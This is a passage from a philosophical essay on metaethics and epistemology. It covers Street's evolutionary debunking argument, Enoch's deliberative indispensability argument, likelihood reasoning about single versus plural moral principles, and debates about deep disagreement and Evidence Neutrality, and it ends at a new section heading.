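Harman says little about where our moral sensibility comes from. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has shaped it profoundly. Street's target is the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as our desires, feelings of approval and judgments about reasons. This view is narrower than moral realism in general.

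People in most cultures think they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return kindness. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection worked directly on basic tendencies that we partly share with chimpanzees, and that these tendencies influenced our considered judgments. She acknowledges that the evolutionary details are speculative.

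Realists of the kind Street criticizes can say that selection had nothing to do with the independent truths about value. But then it would be an astonishing coincidence if selection had led us to them. She compares letting selection shape our value judgments to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We can't rely on reflection to correct these judgments, because we can evaluate them only by means of other value judgments, which selection has also influenced.

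Alternatively, realists can say that our ancestors benefited from recognizing truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account. On her rival "adaptive link" account, value judgments were useful because of the behavior they led to. For example, ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and more of their children survived. This explanation works whether or not the judgment was true.

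Street argues that the adaptive link account is better than the tracking account in three ways. It is more parsimonious because it doesn't posit independent truths about value. It is clearer, since we know how failing to notice a predator could kill you, but not how failing to notice an independent truth about value could. And it explains more. For example, people have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. This tendency would have helped our ancestors by directing their aid toward relatives and people likely to return it. The tracking account doesn't explain it unless outsiders really deserve worse treatment.

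This last advantage seems the most important. The adaptive link account predicts the judgments people make, including those we now think mistaken, whereas the tracking account predicts only true ones. So the case for the adaptive link account would be strong even if positing fewer kinds of fact were no advantage.

Realists who identify facts about value with natural facts can reply that we evolved to notice them just as we evolved to notice fires and cliffs. Street answers that we would still have to know which natural facts are the valuable ones, and that if this doesn't depend on our attitudes, it is again unclear why natural selection would have led us to the right answer.

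*Scientific Unity in Street's Darwinian Dilemma* claims that realism has an advantage in simplicity. Realists can use one tracking account for both our moral attitudes and our attitudes about what to believe, while some anti-realists need an adaptive link account for moral attitudes and a tracking account for attitudes about what to believe. Realists therefore need more kinds of fact but fewer kinds of explanation than these anti-realists. But this is an advantage only if the tracking account works for both kinds of attitude, and it is much easier to see how good habits of belief would have helped our ancestors find food than how independent moral truths would have helped them.

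Another realist, David Enoch, argues that evolution could have led us toward moral truths even if our ancestors didn't detect them. Faraci (2012) explains the idea in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, a review of Enoch's book. If survival is good, and selection favored judgments that promote survival, then those judgments will tend to favor something good. The match between our judgments and the truth is then no coincidence. But the explanation starts from the judgment that survival is good, which selection would have given us even if it were false. As with faulty color vision, relying on our value judgments can't remove Street's specific reason for doubting them.

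Even if these replies fail, another handout from Harvard University observes that Street's argument shows at most that either there are no independent truths about value or we know very little about them. The philosopher Richard Joyce, who also uses evolution to challenge our moral beliefs, draws the second kind of conclusion. He imagines learning that your belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo came from a pill. You should then stop relying on the belief until you find other evidence, but you shouldn't conclude that Napoleon won. Similarly, if evolution would have given us our moral beliefs whether or not they were true, we may have no justification for them, but they could still be true. Someone who denies that there are moral truths, rather than suspending judgment, has to explain why the prior probability of such truths is low.

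### Indispensable for what?

Enoch also rejects premise 3 of the argument against moral facts. As Faraci explains, he agrees that we shouldn't believe in redundant things, but denies that everything we don't need for explanation is redundant. *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, Enoch's 2007 paper, compares truths about what we ought to do with the numbers that scientists need for their theories. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out the argument in this way:

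1. If something is indispensable to a project that we can't rationally give up, we are justified in believing that it exists.
2. Deciding what to do is such a project.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deciding what to do.

Therefore, we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

These are truths about what we have reason to do that can't be restated in other terms. The idea behind premise 3 is that someone choosing between two jobs is trying to discover which one they have more reason to take, and that this would make little sense if there were nothing to discover.

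Enoch defends premise 1 by asking why we may infer that electrons exist because our best explanations include them. He answers that we can't rationally give up explaining things, and that we can't hope to succeed at it unless we trust the best explanation. He challenges his opponents to say why, if that is a good enough reason to believe in electrons, needing something in order to decide what to do isn't a good enough reason to believe in it.

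McPherson and Plunkett, in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, object that needing a belief is different from having evidence for it. They imagine that Hallie believes she sings exactly like Steve Perry of the band Journey, despite what her friends say and what she hears. A demon will torture every sentient being if she stops believing it. She has an excellent practical reason to keep the belief, but no evidence that it is true. McPherson and Plunkett argue that evidence must have some positive connection to truth, and that a belief's usefulness in deciding what to do doesn't supply one.

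Enoch could reply that our trust in the best explanation has no better foundation. Worsnip grants this for the sake of argument and still finds a difference. We can't explain things without inferring that the best explanation is true, so our need to explain may justify that method, and with it our belief in electrons. But people deciding which job to take don't infer that whatever their decision presupposes must exist. Only a philosopher arguing for realism reasons that way, and we could give up that argument and still make decisions. So our need to make decisions doesn't justify inferring that normative truths exist because our decisions presuppose them.

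Premise 3 is also doubtful. McPherson and Plunkett question whether anyone needs to believe in irreducible truths in order to decide what to do. Faraci points out that someone who identifies moral facts with natural ones could accept that we need normative truths and deny only that they are irreducible. Enoch replies mainly by appealing to an intuition that moral facts are "just too different" from natural facts, but his opponents don't share it. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, tries to improve the argument by claiming that we need the belief in irreducible normative truths to inquire successfully. This may connect the belief more closely to evidence, but it leaves open whether the truths we need must be irreducible.

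I'd not say that Enoch's argument earns moral facts their place.

But it does show that premise 3 needs its own defense. The razor forbids us to multiply things beyond necessity, and a critic of moral facts has to argue that explanatory necessity is the only kind that counts.

### Truths that nobody posited

A simpler reply is that nobody introduced moral truths to explain anything. As McPherson and Plunkett note, many people care about moral truths because they seem to need them to make sense of their practical lives. A forum essay, *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, argues that we believe moral truths, like the axioms of logic, because they seem true when we think about them carefully. For example, the agony dinosaurs suffered seems to have been bad even before anyone existed to have an opinion about it. On this view, asking what the badness explains is as misguided as asking what a law of logic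 explains.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats moral truths as a failed scientific hypothesis, but we can still ask why moral claims seem true. Suppose there is a 0.99 chance that torture would seem wrong to us whether or not there are moral truths, because evolution and upbringing would produce the same impression without them. Then the likelihood ratio is 1, and the impression shouldn't change anyone's odds that there are moral truths.

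Realists can answer that this treats direct insight as if it were evidence. We believe that 2 + 2 = 4 without first working out how likely it would be to seem true if it were false. Realists must then explain why moral impressions are more like arithmetic than like the impression that our own group deserves better treatment. The razor doesn't help with this, because the two sides disagree about whether moral impressions should be explained away or are cases of simply seeing what is true.

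### One principle or several duties?

If there are moral truths, they may rest on one basic principle or several. Utilitarians derive them all from one principle, that we should do whatever produces the most well-being. Kantians also rely on one, the categorical imperative, one version of which is that we should act only on rules we could will everyone to follow. The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought there are several basic duties, such as keeping promises, returning kindness and not injuring people, and that nothing deeper unifies them. He wrote that loyalty to the facts is "worth more than a symmetrical architectonic or a hastily reached simplicity".

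Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, uses the likelihood argument to explain why a single principle might be more probable than several separate duties. Take ten kinds of act that most people think are wrong, such as injuring someone, breaking a promise and failing to return a kindness. If all we know is that there are separate duties, each kind of act could be wrong or permissible independently of the others. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns for *n* kinds of act, or 1,024 for ten. If all the patterns are equally probable, the actual one has a probability of 1/1,024.

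Suppose that a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong. Each candidate feature gives one pattern, so *m* candidates give *m* patterns. If there are five equally probable candidates and one of them gives the actual pattern, that pattern has a probability of 1/5.

The evidence is therefore about 205 times as probable if there is a single principle as it is if there are separate duties. Someone who began by thinking separate duties 100 times as probable as a single principle should end up thinking a single principle about twice as probable. We reason the same way when two students hand in identical essays and we infer that they worked together.

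### How much do the numbers depend on?

Ross could object to treating the ten duties as ten tosses of a coin. If separate duties give each kind of act a 0.9 chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is higher than the rival hypothesis's 1/5. The two hypotheses do equally well when the chance for each act is about 0.85. But Ross would have to explain, without relying on our judgments about these acts, why the chance is so high. If he says that each of them lets somebody down, he has started to describe a feature they share.

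It also matters how we chose the acts. If we picked ten because we already thought them wrong, neither hypothesis makes it surprising that all ten are wrong. A fair test would use a list drawn up without regard to our verdicts, including acts such as telling jokes and walking on the grass. The single principle would then have to give the right answer about the harmless acts too.

The 1/5 figure depends on there being only five candidate features. If there were 2,000, and only one gave the actual pattern, the pattern's probability would be 1/2,000, and the evidence would favor separate duties. Philosophers have seriously proposed only a few features, but they proposed them partly because those features fit our judgments. If we allow features such as "causes suffering, except to people who deserve it", the list has no obvious end. Excluding such features because they are complicated would assume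 the preference for simple principles that the argument was supposed to support.

The argument also assumes that we know the pattern of right and wrong, but we have only our judgments, and no simple principle fits all of them. Suppose the best of the five features agrees with eight of our ten judgments, and the other four fit so badly that we can ignore them. Suppose also that each judgment independently has a 10% chance of being mistaken. The probability of our judgments on the single-principle hypothesis is then 1/5 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.00086. The probability on the hypothesis of separate duties is still 1/1,024, or about 0.00098, because each judgment was equally likely to go either way.

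| Chance that a judgment is mistaken | Probability if there is one principle | Probability if there are separate duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00002 | 0.00098 | About 53 to 1 for separate duties |
| 10% | 0.00086 | 0.00098 | Nearly even |
| 20% | 0.00134 | 0.00098 | About 1.4 to 1 for one principle |

So the razor's force in moral argument depends heavily on how far we trust our moral judgments. Zhao thinks this helps explain why realists disagree about moral theory. Ross thought our basic duties were as self-evident as mathematical axioms, and his theory stayed close to common sense. Huemer thinks bias and other unreliable influences may have produced many of our moral intuitions, and he is willing to reject many of them. Realists also differ about how simple they expect morality to be. Those who think moral facts are part of nature often expect them to be simple because nature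 often is, while those who think moral facts are separate from nature have less reason to expect this.

The calculation assumes that our mistakes are independent, but Street gives us reason to think they may have a common source. She says that our value judgments look like a "disparate mishmash" until we see what unites them, which is that they tended to promote reproduction. This makes it hard to use the razor both against moral facts and in favor of a single moral principle. Under the likelihood argument, we should look for a common explanation of the pattern in our judgments, and if Street is right, natural selection already explains it without a moral principle. Anyone who infers a principle from the pattern has to show that the principle explains something that selection doesn't.

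### Simplicity without moral truths

Zhao argues that only realists can use the likelihood argument, because it gives us reason to think that a simple theory is more likely to match the moral facts. His "realism" includes the view that moral truths depend on our attitudes, so it covers some views that Street calls anti-realist. He thinks the argument is unavailable to error theorists, who hold that no moral claims are true, and to non-cognitivists, who hold that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval and don't describe facts.

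Some non-cognitivists, called quasi-realists, hope to keep the argument by explaining talk of moral truth in their own terms. On their view, to say that it is true that lying is wrong is just to say that lying is wrong. They could then assign probabilities to moral claims and apply Bayes' theorem as realists do. But it is hard to say what a probability would be if a moral judgment is an attitude. Michael Smith points out that if I disapprove of murder more strongly than of theft, this reflects how wrong I think murder is, not how sure I am. Another proposal is that people are less sure when their attitudes are more ambivalent. Zhao replies that nobody has shown why ambivalence should obey the rules of probability, though he doesn't claim that quasi-realists never could.

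Anti-realists might instead value simplicity because a simple theory is easier to use. But utilitarianism is easy to state and often very hard to apply, since it requires predicting the consequences of everything we could do. Most people also judge everyday cases quickly without any theory. Convenience is no guide to how many of our judgments we should give up for a simpler theory, whereas realists can weigh simplicity against fit with our judgments by asking how much each affects the probability that a theory is true.

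There may be a moral reason to avoid arbitrary distinctions. Shelly Kagan, a defender of consequentialism, calls a distinction "dangling" if nothing more general explains why it matters. A slaveholder might find that a distinction based on skin color fits his intuitions about whom to help, but this wouldn't justify it. Kagan argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm also dangles, and that we should reject it too. His objection resembles Smart's complaint that nonphysical sensations would dangle from the laws of physics.

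Zhao makes two good objections. First, most people think that intentionally drowning someone is much worse than failing to save them, and they may be more confident of this than of any general ban on dangling distinctions. Second, explanations have to stop somewhere, so Kagan's own distinction between producing the most good and producing less also dangles. Kagan could reply that one dangling distinction is better than five, but that assumes the preference for simplicity he needed to defend. Kagan's example still shows that an anti-realist can have reason to reject a particular distinction, if they find on reflection that they don't endorse it.

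Finally, anti-realists may simply like general principles. Jonathan Bennett attributed his own taste for them to a wish to be "whole and interconnected" as a person. Zhao objects that moral judgments apply to other people, and that it is wrong to condemn them on the basis of a preference they don't share, just as one person shouldn't insist on a movie when everyone else in the group wants to go to the park. But the principle that we should compromise in such cases is itself a moral view. An anti-realist could also reply that wanting to keep our ordinary judgments is a preference too. Zhao's argument does show that anti-realists of this kind can't tell others that the simpler theory is more likely to be true.

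### Should we expect morality to be simple?

One argument from online discussion forums is that moral realism goes well with a simple morality and anti-realism with a complicated one. If values come from human nature, they can be complicated without violating the razor, since we already know that human beings are complicated. If moral truths are a basic part of reality, each additional principle is one more thing we have no other reason to believe in.

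This seems right about basic moral truths, and it is a problem for Ross, because each of his several duties would be a fundamental truth that nothing explains. But the argument doesn't link complexity with anti-realism in general. Someone who thinks moral truths are truths about human welfare is a realist, and can expect them to be as complicated as human welfare is. An anti-realist might value only one thing.

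The other argument is that we should expect simple answers only to simple questions. "What is the shape of Africa?" is about one particular continent on one particular planet, so we have no reason to expect a simple answer. "How do continents form?" is more general, and we can reasonably hope for a simpler one. Similarly, the razor favors a simple theory of what it is for anything to have preferences, but it gives us no reason to think that human preferences are simple.

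The razor has a modest role in describing human preferences. Someone describing what people care about shouldn't add a value just to accommodate a single odd verdict, as a mapmaker shouldn't add an inlet that no survey supports. But they also shouldn't leave out values people really hold to make the description simpler.

Whether the distinction counts against utilitarianism depends on what moral philosophers are asking. If they want to know what any rational being ought to do, their question isn't specifically about human beings, and a simple answer would be less surprising. If they want to know what human beings would care about after careful reflection, Ross's list is the sort of answer we should expect.

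## Does rational argument need shared principles at all?

Ross and the utilitarians can argue about which moral principles are basic because they agree about a great deal, including that breaking a promise usually needs an excuse. According to the common-ground charge, we couldn't argue like this with someone who rejected the razor or principles like it. Before considering the razor, we should ask whether rational argument requires shared principles at all.

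Whether rational argument needs shared principles depends on what we want an argument to achieve. Suppose Ana reads a notice saying the library is closed today, and Ben insists it's open. Ana has a good reason for her view whether or not Ben listens. If she shows him the notice and it changes his mind, she has also persuaded him. But they could come to agree without anyone giving a reason. In *A Vote for Reason*, Lynch (2012) imagines a drug in the water supply that makes almost everyone vote the way you do. Many of us would hesitate to use it, because we want our reasons to convince people. Having a good reason, persuading the other side and reaching agreement are different aims, and a dispute can achieve any one of them without the others.

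### Fish, ice cream and record books

The best-known argument that we need shared principles is in Fogelin's *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). He starts with a couple discussing a shopping trip. One chooses a certain road so they can pick up the fish last. The other wants to go to the grocery store last so the ice cream won't melt. The first objects that traffic is terrible that way at this hour, and the second points out that it's Saturday. Each remark works as a reason because both people know the local roads and prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream.

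Arguers also share ways of settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up in an official record book. If one of them asked why anybody should trust record books at all, Fogelin thinks we would dismiss the question instead of trying to answer it.

His argument is roughly this:

1. To argue with someone is to offer them reasons that draw on beliefs, preferences and procedures that both of you share.
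2. Some disputes come from a clash between the two sides' underlying principles, so the sides lack the shared background they would need.

Therefore, in those disputes, argument is impossible.

Fogelin calls such disputes deep disagreements. A dispute can be heated or endless without being deep, because one person may just be pig-headed. Calling someone pig-headed implies that they are ignoring reasons they would recognize as good if they had less at stake, so the accusation assumes common ground. In a deep disagreement, both sides may be unbiased, consistent and careful.

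One of Fogelin's examples is the dispute over racial quotas. Opponents say that quotas are unfair to individuals, since some people who benefit never suffered from prejudice and some who lose out never gained from it. Supporters say that white people as a group wronged black people as a group, so black people as a group have a claim against white people as a group. Both sides could accept the same history and statistics and still disagree about whether groups can have moral claims, and he doesn't see how anyone could settle that.

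He takes the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared the things we exempt from doubt to hinges on which our questions turn. Wittgenstein imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. He thought we could give them some reasons to stop, but wrote that "At the end of reasons comes persuasion", by which he meant something like missionaries converting natives.

Fogelin concludes that the conditions for having these arguments don't exist, which is a stronger claim than that the arguments never end. His own examples don't support his conclusion. He describes both sides of the quota dispute clearly, and remarks that in his experience everyone sees some force in the appeal to individual rights. If so, supporters of quotas accept part of what their opponents rely on. Fogelin also allows that someone whose views on one subject seem mad to us may be an expert on short-term leases.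 People can therefore disagree about a basic principle and still share a great deal else, so we need a further reason to think that what they share won't help.

### Reasons the other side can recognize

Lynch offers such a reason for principles about how to form beliefs. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, begin with what it is to give somebody a reason. You give Ben a reason to believe something if he would recognize it as a reason were he to reason consistently from his own principles. He doesn't have to recognize it in fact, since he may be tired or stubborn. They then argue, in slightly simplified form:

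1. To defend a principle against someone who challenges it, you must give them a reason to believe it.
2. The only arguments for a fundamental epistemic principle, such as the principle that our senses are reliable, rely on that same principle.
3. Someone who challenges the principle would not recognize such an argument as a reason.

Therefore, nobody can defend a fundamental epistemic principle against someone who challenges it.

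Premise 2 follows from the fact that reasons run out. To illustrate the conclusion, Lynch and Silva describe Susan and Sally, who are looking at a lake. Susan believes there is a lake. Sally has the same experience but believes she is in a simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*, and that there is no lake. She always acts as if there were one, so she gets by well. Susan can support her method by checking her past beliefs against what she sees, and Sally can support hers in the same way, by interpreting everything she checks as part of the simulation. Neither can give the other a reason to switch.

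This argument is about persuasion. Lynch and Silva don't conclude that Susan is ignorant, and if her senses are reliable she may well know that there is a lake. But they think the encounter is also a problem for the view that her circular argument justifies her in believing that her senses are reliable. Suppose that it does, and that she justifiably believes that it does. She then realizes that she would have found Sally's argument just as satisfying in Sally's position, so she stops believing that her senses are reliable. Lynch and Silva think we couldn't blame her. But they also think it is always blameworthy to suspend judgment about something while believing that one is justified in believing it. Since these claims can't all be true, they suggest giving up the claim that a circular argument can justify someone in Susan's situation.

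The weakest of these claims seems to be that Susan is blameless. She could have imagined someone like Sally at any time. If imagining Sally gives Susan no reason to doubt her own eyesight, meeting Sally seems to give her little reason either. So the argument shows that Susan can't persuade Sally, but it gives less support to the claim that meeting Sally weakens Susan's own position.

Lynch has suggested elsewhere that people in this situation could still give each other practical reasons. They could ask which methods they would choose if they didn't know what the world was like or which methods worked in it. He thinks they would favor methods that anyone can use and repeat. Such reasons might get them to adopt a common method, which matters if they have to make decisions together. But as with the pragmatic defense of the razor, a reason to use a method isn't a reason to think it leads to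 the truth.

### The Tortoise

Some of what arguers must share isn't a belief. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, illustrated this in an 1895 dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple argument:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
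- Z: Therefore, the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept Z. Achilles says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too and has Achilles write it down as C, but he still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles asks him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees to D, and they go on like this indefinitely.

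The Tortoise accepts everything Achilles adds, all of which is true, but he never draws the conclusion. If we state a rule of inference and add the statement to our premises, we still need a rule to get from the longer list to the conclusion. We must therefore follow at least one rule, and believing that the rule is correct can't take the place of following it.

The razor was the third premise in the materialist's argument against dualism. Stated as a premise, it is an ordinary claim, and the conclusion follows by deduction alone. Unlike the Tortoise, a critic who rejects the razor can see that the argument is valid, say which premise they reject, and ask for a defense of it.

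But someone can accept the razor as a claim without using it. Suppose Carla agrees that the simpler of two hypotheses is more probable when other things are equal. She also agrees that one burglar is a simpler hypothesis than two, and that other things are equal here. Yet she goes on treating the two hypotheses as equally probable. It won't help to ask her to accept that she should change her odds, because she will accept that too and still not change them.

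Conversely, a philosopher might deny that simplicity is evidence of anything and still, like everyone else, expect emeralds to stay green after 2050. So "rejecting the razor" can mean denying that claim or failing to weigh hypotheses by their simplicity. Yudkowsky's remark that one can't argue with a rock fits Carla, who doesn't respond to the considerations she accepts, but not a philosopher who denies the claim and gives reasons. Whether debate requires all of us to weigh hypotheses by their simplicity, whatever we say about it, is a separate question.

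### Can we agree to suspend judgment?

Fogelin concludes that nobody can rationally resolve a deep disagreement. Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, replies that there is always a rational resolution, because the two sides can suspend judgment. Suppose you and I disagree about who won the 1955 World Series. My encyclopedia supports me, and your equally good one supports you. Whichever book each of us read first, we should both suspend judgment until we learn more, and once we do, we no longer disagree.

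Feldman thinks the same holds for basic principles. Our evidence as a whole supports the claim that groups have moral standing, counts against it, or is neutral. In each case one attitude is rational, and both sides should adopt it. He says a rational resolution is available if some way of presenting arguments and evidence *should* lead them to agree, whether or not they will.

He considers several ways to resist this conclusion:

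- Each side might have evidence that it can't share. But if you tell me that you have such evidence, that should carry much the same weight with me.
- The same evidence might make different responses reasonable. But then we can discuss what the evidence supports. And if I think your response is as reasonable as mine, it is hard to see what I am rejecting in it.
- Basic principles might be beyond rational assessment. But then I have no grounds for thinking that mine is the right one, and I should suspend judgment.

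Henderson (2020) objects that this resolution is superficial, and that Fogelin had something more substantial in mind. Feldman admits that people who suspend judgment resolve their disagreement without resolving the issue. A government still has to decide whether to adopt quotas. Feldman shows that both sides ought to end up in agreement, but not that either can persuade the other or will have good reason for a view about quotas.

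Suspending judgment about a principle also affects the two sides differently. Suppose a materialist and a critic agree that, simplicity aside, materialism and dualism are equally probable. The materialist thinks that simplicity makes materialism ten times as probable as dualism, and the critic thinks that it makes no difference. If suspending judgment about the razor means not using it, the materialist has to give up the argument and accept even odds, which the critic already accepted.

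They could instead treat the razor as having an even chance of being correct. Materialism has a probability of about 0.91 if simplicity counts and 0.5 if it doesn't, which averages to about 0.7. Materialism is then still more probable, but by less than the materialist thought. To agree to suspend judgment, they would first have to agree on what that involves, and a dispute about that is partly a dispute about how to reason.

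### Building common ground

In *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, Lugg (1986) agrees with much of Fogelin's description of these disputes but thinks Fogelin draws the wrong conclusion from it. He points out that people on both sides of the quota debate plainly are arguing, some of them very well. They share many beliefs, though not enough to settle the question at present. Lugg suggests that shared beliefs are usually a result of debate rather than a precondition for it. By arguing, people can bring out hidden strengths in their own view and hidden weaknesses in their opponents', and may discover that they have to revise the views they began with.

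For example, someone who denies that groups can have moral claims may also think that a country should repay money it borrowed before most of its citizens were born. If the supporter of quotas points this out, the opponent has to explain how a country can owe money if only individuals have moral obligations. There may be a good explanation, but the supporter has given a reason in Lynch's sense, since it relies on something the opponent already accepts. Neither needed to know in advance that they shared this belief.

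Lugg's reply works well for quotas because there are arguments about group claims that don't assume an answer. It doesn't help Susan and Sally, because Sally will interpret whatever Susan points out by her own method. Lugg notes that Wittgenstein was interested in much stranger doubts than Fogelin was, such as doubting that one has two hands. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees with Fogelin that some disagreements could be too deep for anyone to resolve rationally. Lugg doesn't promise that argument will always bring agreement, but he thinks the lack of a guarantee is no reason not to try.

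Other philosophers think that Fogelin overestimates what we need to resolve a dispute rationally. Turner and Wright separate his modest claim, that argument can't resolve some disputes, from his radical claim, that there is no rational way to resolve them. The difference matters because argument isn't the only rational way to change someone's mind. If a friend doubts that a restaurant is any good, you may do better to take them there than to argue.

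In *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, Pritchard thinks that people with different hinges can still make progress indirectly, by using other things they have in common to change the beliefs that surround the disputed one. Religious and political conversions often seem to happen this way, when someone gives up one belief after another until the central one no longer fits with the rest.

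Some argumentation theorists think that arguers need to share certain skills and commitments to procedure, rather than beliefs about the matter in dispute. These commitments presumably include listening to objections, answering them, and withdrawing what one can't defend. They are harder to keep when people's beliefs are very far apart, which may be why shared beliefs look essential. The theorists seem right about what it takes to have an argument, but Susan and Sally could follow every rule and never change each other's minds.

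*Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning* raises the worry that if two sides had no shared background, we could hardly call their difference a disagreement. If I say that the Earth is billions of years old and you say that it is 6,000 years old, we contradict each other only if we mean roughly the same by "Earth" and "year". So people who really disagree must share something, though not necessarily enough for either side to persuade the other.

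### Disagreeing about the method

Ranalli's *What is Deep Disagreement?* (2018) describes two neighbors, Henry and Richard. Henry is a creationist who believes on the authority of the Bible that the Earth is no more than 6,000 years old, and that scientists have been misleading us. Richard is an atheist who accepts the geological evidence. People who disagree about a restaurant bill can usually find the mistake by redoing the sum, but Henry and Richard could repeat their reasons all day without settling their dispute. Ranalli warns that this shows only that the dispute is persistent, and that there may still be a rational way to resolve it.

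Melchior (2023), in *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, tries to say exactly when a disagreement can't be rationally resolved. He calls you objectively rational if you believe what your evidence supports, and subjectively rational if you believe what you *think* it supports. Two people have a rationally irresolvable disagreement, on his account, if both are honest and subjectively rational, but no available method would lead them to agree that both also consider a proper way to settle the question. He holds their views about proper methods fixed, because otherwise we could resolve any disagreement by raising one person in the other's culture.

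He then shows how little it takes to resolve a dispute like Henry and Richard's. It would be enough for Henry to accept a single geological method that could override the Bible, or for Richard to accept a single passage that could override the geology. It would also be enough for both to trust a religious leader who is a trained geologist. They need to trust the same method or person on this question, but they don't have to agree about their most basic principles.

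Melchior's definition also rules out the explanation that philosophical disputes persist because there is no way to settle them. If two rational people agreed that they had no proper method for settling a question, they would both suspend judgment, and their disagreement would end. So when a dispute between rational people continues, at least one of them thinks there is a proper method and the other doesn't accept it. The debate about epiphenomenalism fits this description well. Smart thought no experiment could decide between epiphenomenalism and his own view, but he didn't suspend judgment, because he thought the razor could.

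This helps explain why Feldman and Fogelin seem to be talking past each other. Feldman asks what the two sides ought to believe, given what their evidence really supports. In Henry and Richard's case there is an answer, which is that the Earth is very old. Fogelin asks whether two people who reason as well as they can by their own lights will reach that answer by arguing, and they may not. Both can be right. Melchior's distinction also lets us see how the three outcomes come apart:

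| Case | Does anyone have good reason for a view on the question? | Does anyone persuade the other by giving reasons? | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good encyclopedias conflict | No | No | Yes, if both suspend judgment |
| Two people both trust a crystal ball | No | Yes, by their own standards | Yes |
| Richard argues with Henry | Richard does | No | No |
| Richard argues with a creationist who accepts one dating method | Richard does | Yes | Yes |
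| Someone drugs the water supply | Perhaps not | No | Yes |

In *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, Melchior (2024) proposes that philosophers stop using the term "deep disagreement". Some use it for disagreements that are very hard to resolve, and others for disagreements about deep questions, such as abortion. Lynch defines it more narrowly, as a clash between principles that only circular arguments can support. But he also requires the two sides to share a goal, such as having true beliefs, so on his definition a person who didn't care about truth would not be in deep disagreement with us.

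To show that a dispute can't be resolved rationally, we have to show that nothing the two sides share bears on the question. Finding one principle they don't share isn't enough, because they may share others that are relevant, and it is difficult to rule this out in advance.

### Must we agree on the evidence?

In his 2007 book *The Philosophy of Philosophy*, Timothy Williamson argues that people who can't agree on a principle may not be able to agree on the evidence either. He rejects what he calls Evidence Neutrality, the idea that people engaged in an inquiry can always, in principle, come to agree on whether something is evidence.

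Evidence Neutrality is attractive because it would let evidence settle disputes without favoring either side. But it also encourages people to retreat to weaker claims. If I say that a rock is three billion years old and you deny it, I can't use its age as evidence, so I fall back on something you accept, such as what the laboratory reported. Similarly, instead of saying that someone who looked at a stopped clock doesn't know the time, philosophers often say only that it *seems* to us that the person doesn't know.

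Retreating to evidence that both sides accept can leave an argument without support. Suppose Richard's evidence is that the rock is three billion years old. This refutes Henry's view that the Earth is 6,000 years old, because its probability on that view is 0. Henry won't accept it, so Richard retreats to the fact that the laboratory reported an age of three billion years. Henry expects such a report because he thinks scientists mislead us about the ages of rocks. If the report has a probability of 0.9 whether the Earth is young or old, the likelihood ratio is 1, and Richard has no evidence left. If we accepted Evidence Neutrality, Henry could deprive Richard of his evidence just by believing in a conspiracy.

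Williamson's argument against the principle can be put this way:

1. If Evidence Neutrality is true, nothing counts as evidence unless everyone in the inquiry could come to agree that it does.
2. For almost any claim, there could be someone in the inquiry who would never agree.
3. So if Evidence Neutrality is true, we have almost no evidence.
4. We have plenty of evidence.

Therefore, Evidence Neutrality is false.

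A defender might reply to premise 2 that everyone can agree about how things seem. But a few philosophers deny that beliefs exist, and they could deny that seemings exist too. The defender could also say that "in principle" excludes people as unreasonable as Henry. But that would require a standard of reasonableness that didn't depend on accepting the right evidence, and it is hard to see what that would be.

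If Williamson is right, much debate is still possible. He denies that people can *always* agree on the evidence, but they often can, and then the shared evidence works much as Fogelin's record books do. Where they can't, they can still look for inconsistencies in each other's views, find new evidence, or search for a method that both accept. Lugg makes the related point that if we use only what our opponents accept, we ignore information we think is relevant, which we normally shouldn't do when deciding what to believe. A doctor shouldn't disregard what she learned in medical school because her patient distrusts it, though she may have to leave it out when trying to persuade the patient.

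If we reject Evidence Neutrality, we lose any guarantee that good evidence will move a reasonable opponent. Henry can also cite what the Bible says about creation as evidence that Richard refuses to accept. Williamson can answer that Henry is wrong about what his evidence is, and that saying you have evidence doesn't give you any. This is true, but it won't persuade Henry or help someone who is unsure decide which of them to believe. The externalist's defense of the razor had the same weakness. Rejecting Evidence Neutrality explains how one side can have good reason without being able to persuade the other, but it gives neither side a way to show that it is the one with good reason.

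The razor is more exposed to this problem than most principles because it applies only when other things are equal. People who disagree about the evidence may therefore disagree about whether the razor applies. Harman's argument about moral facts is an example. If our evidence is that people *judge* it wrong to burn a cat, psychology and upbringing may explain that just as well without moral facts, and the razor can count against them. But if our evidence is that burning a cat *is* wrong, the view that there are no moral facts gives that evidence a probability of 0, so other things are not equal and the razor does not apply.

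A nihilist will say that using the wrongness of burning a cat as evidence begs the question. If Evidence Neutrality is false, this charge may be mistaken, because people who know that the act is wrong are entitled to reason from that knowledge. The nihilist will deny that they know it, and neither side can appeal to the razor to settle the dispute, because the two sides don't agree that there is a tie.

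## Is the razor one of the principles that debate cannot do without?

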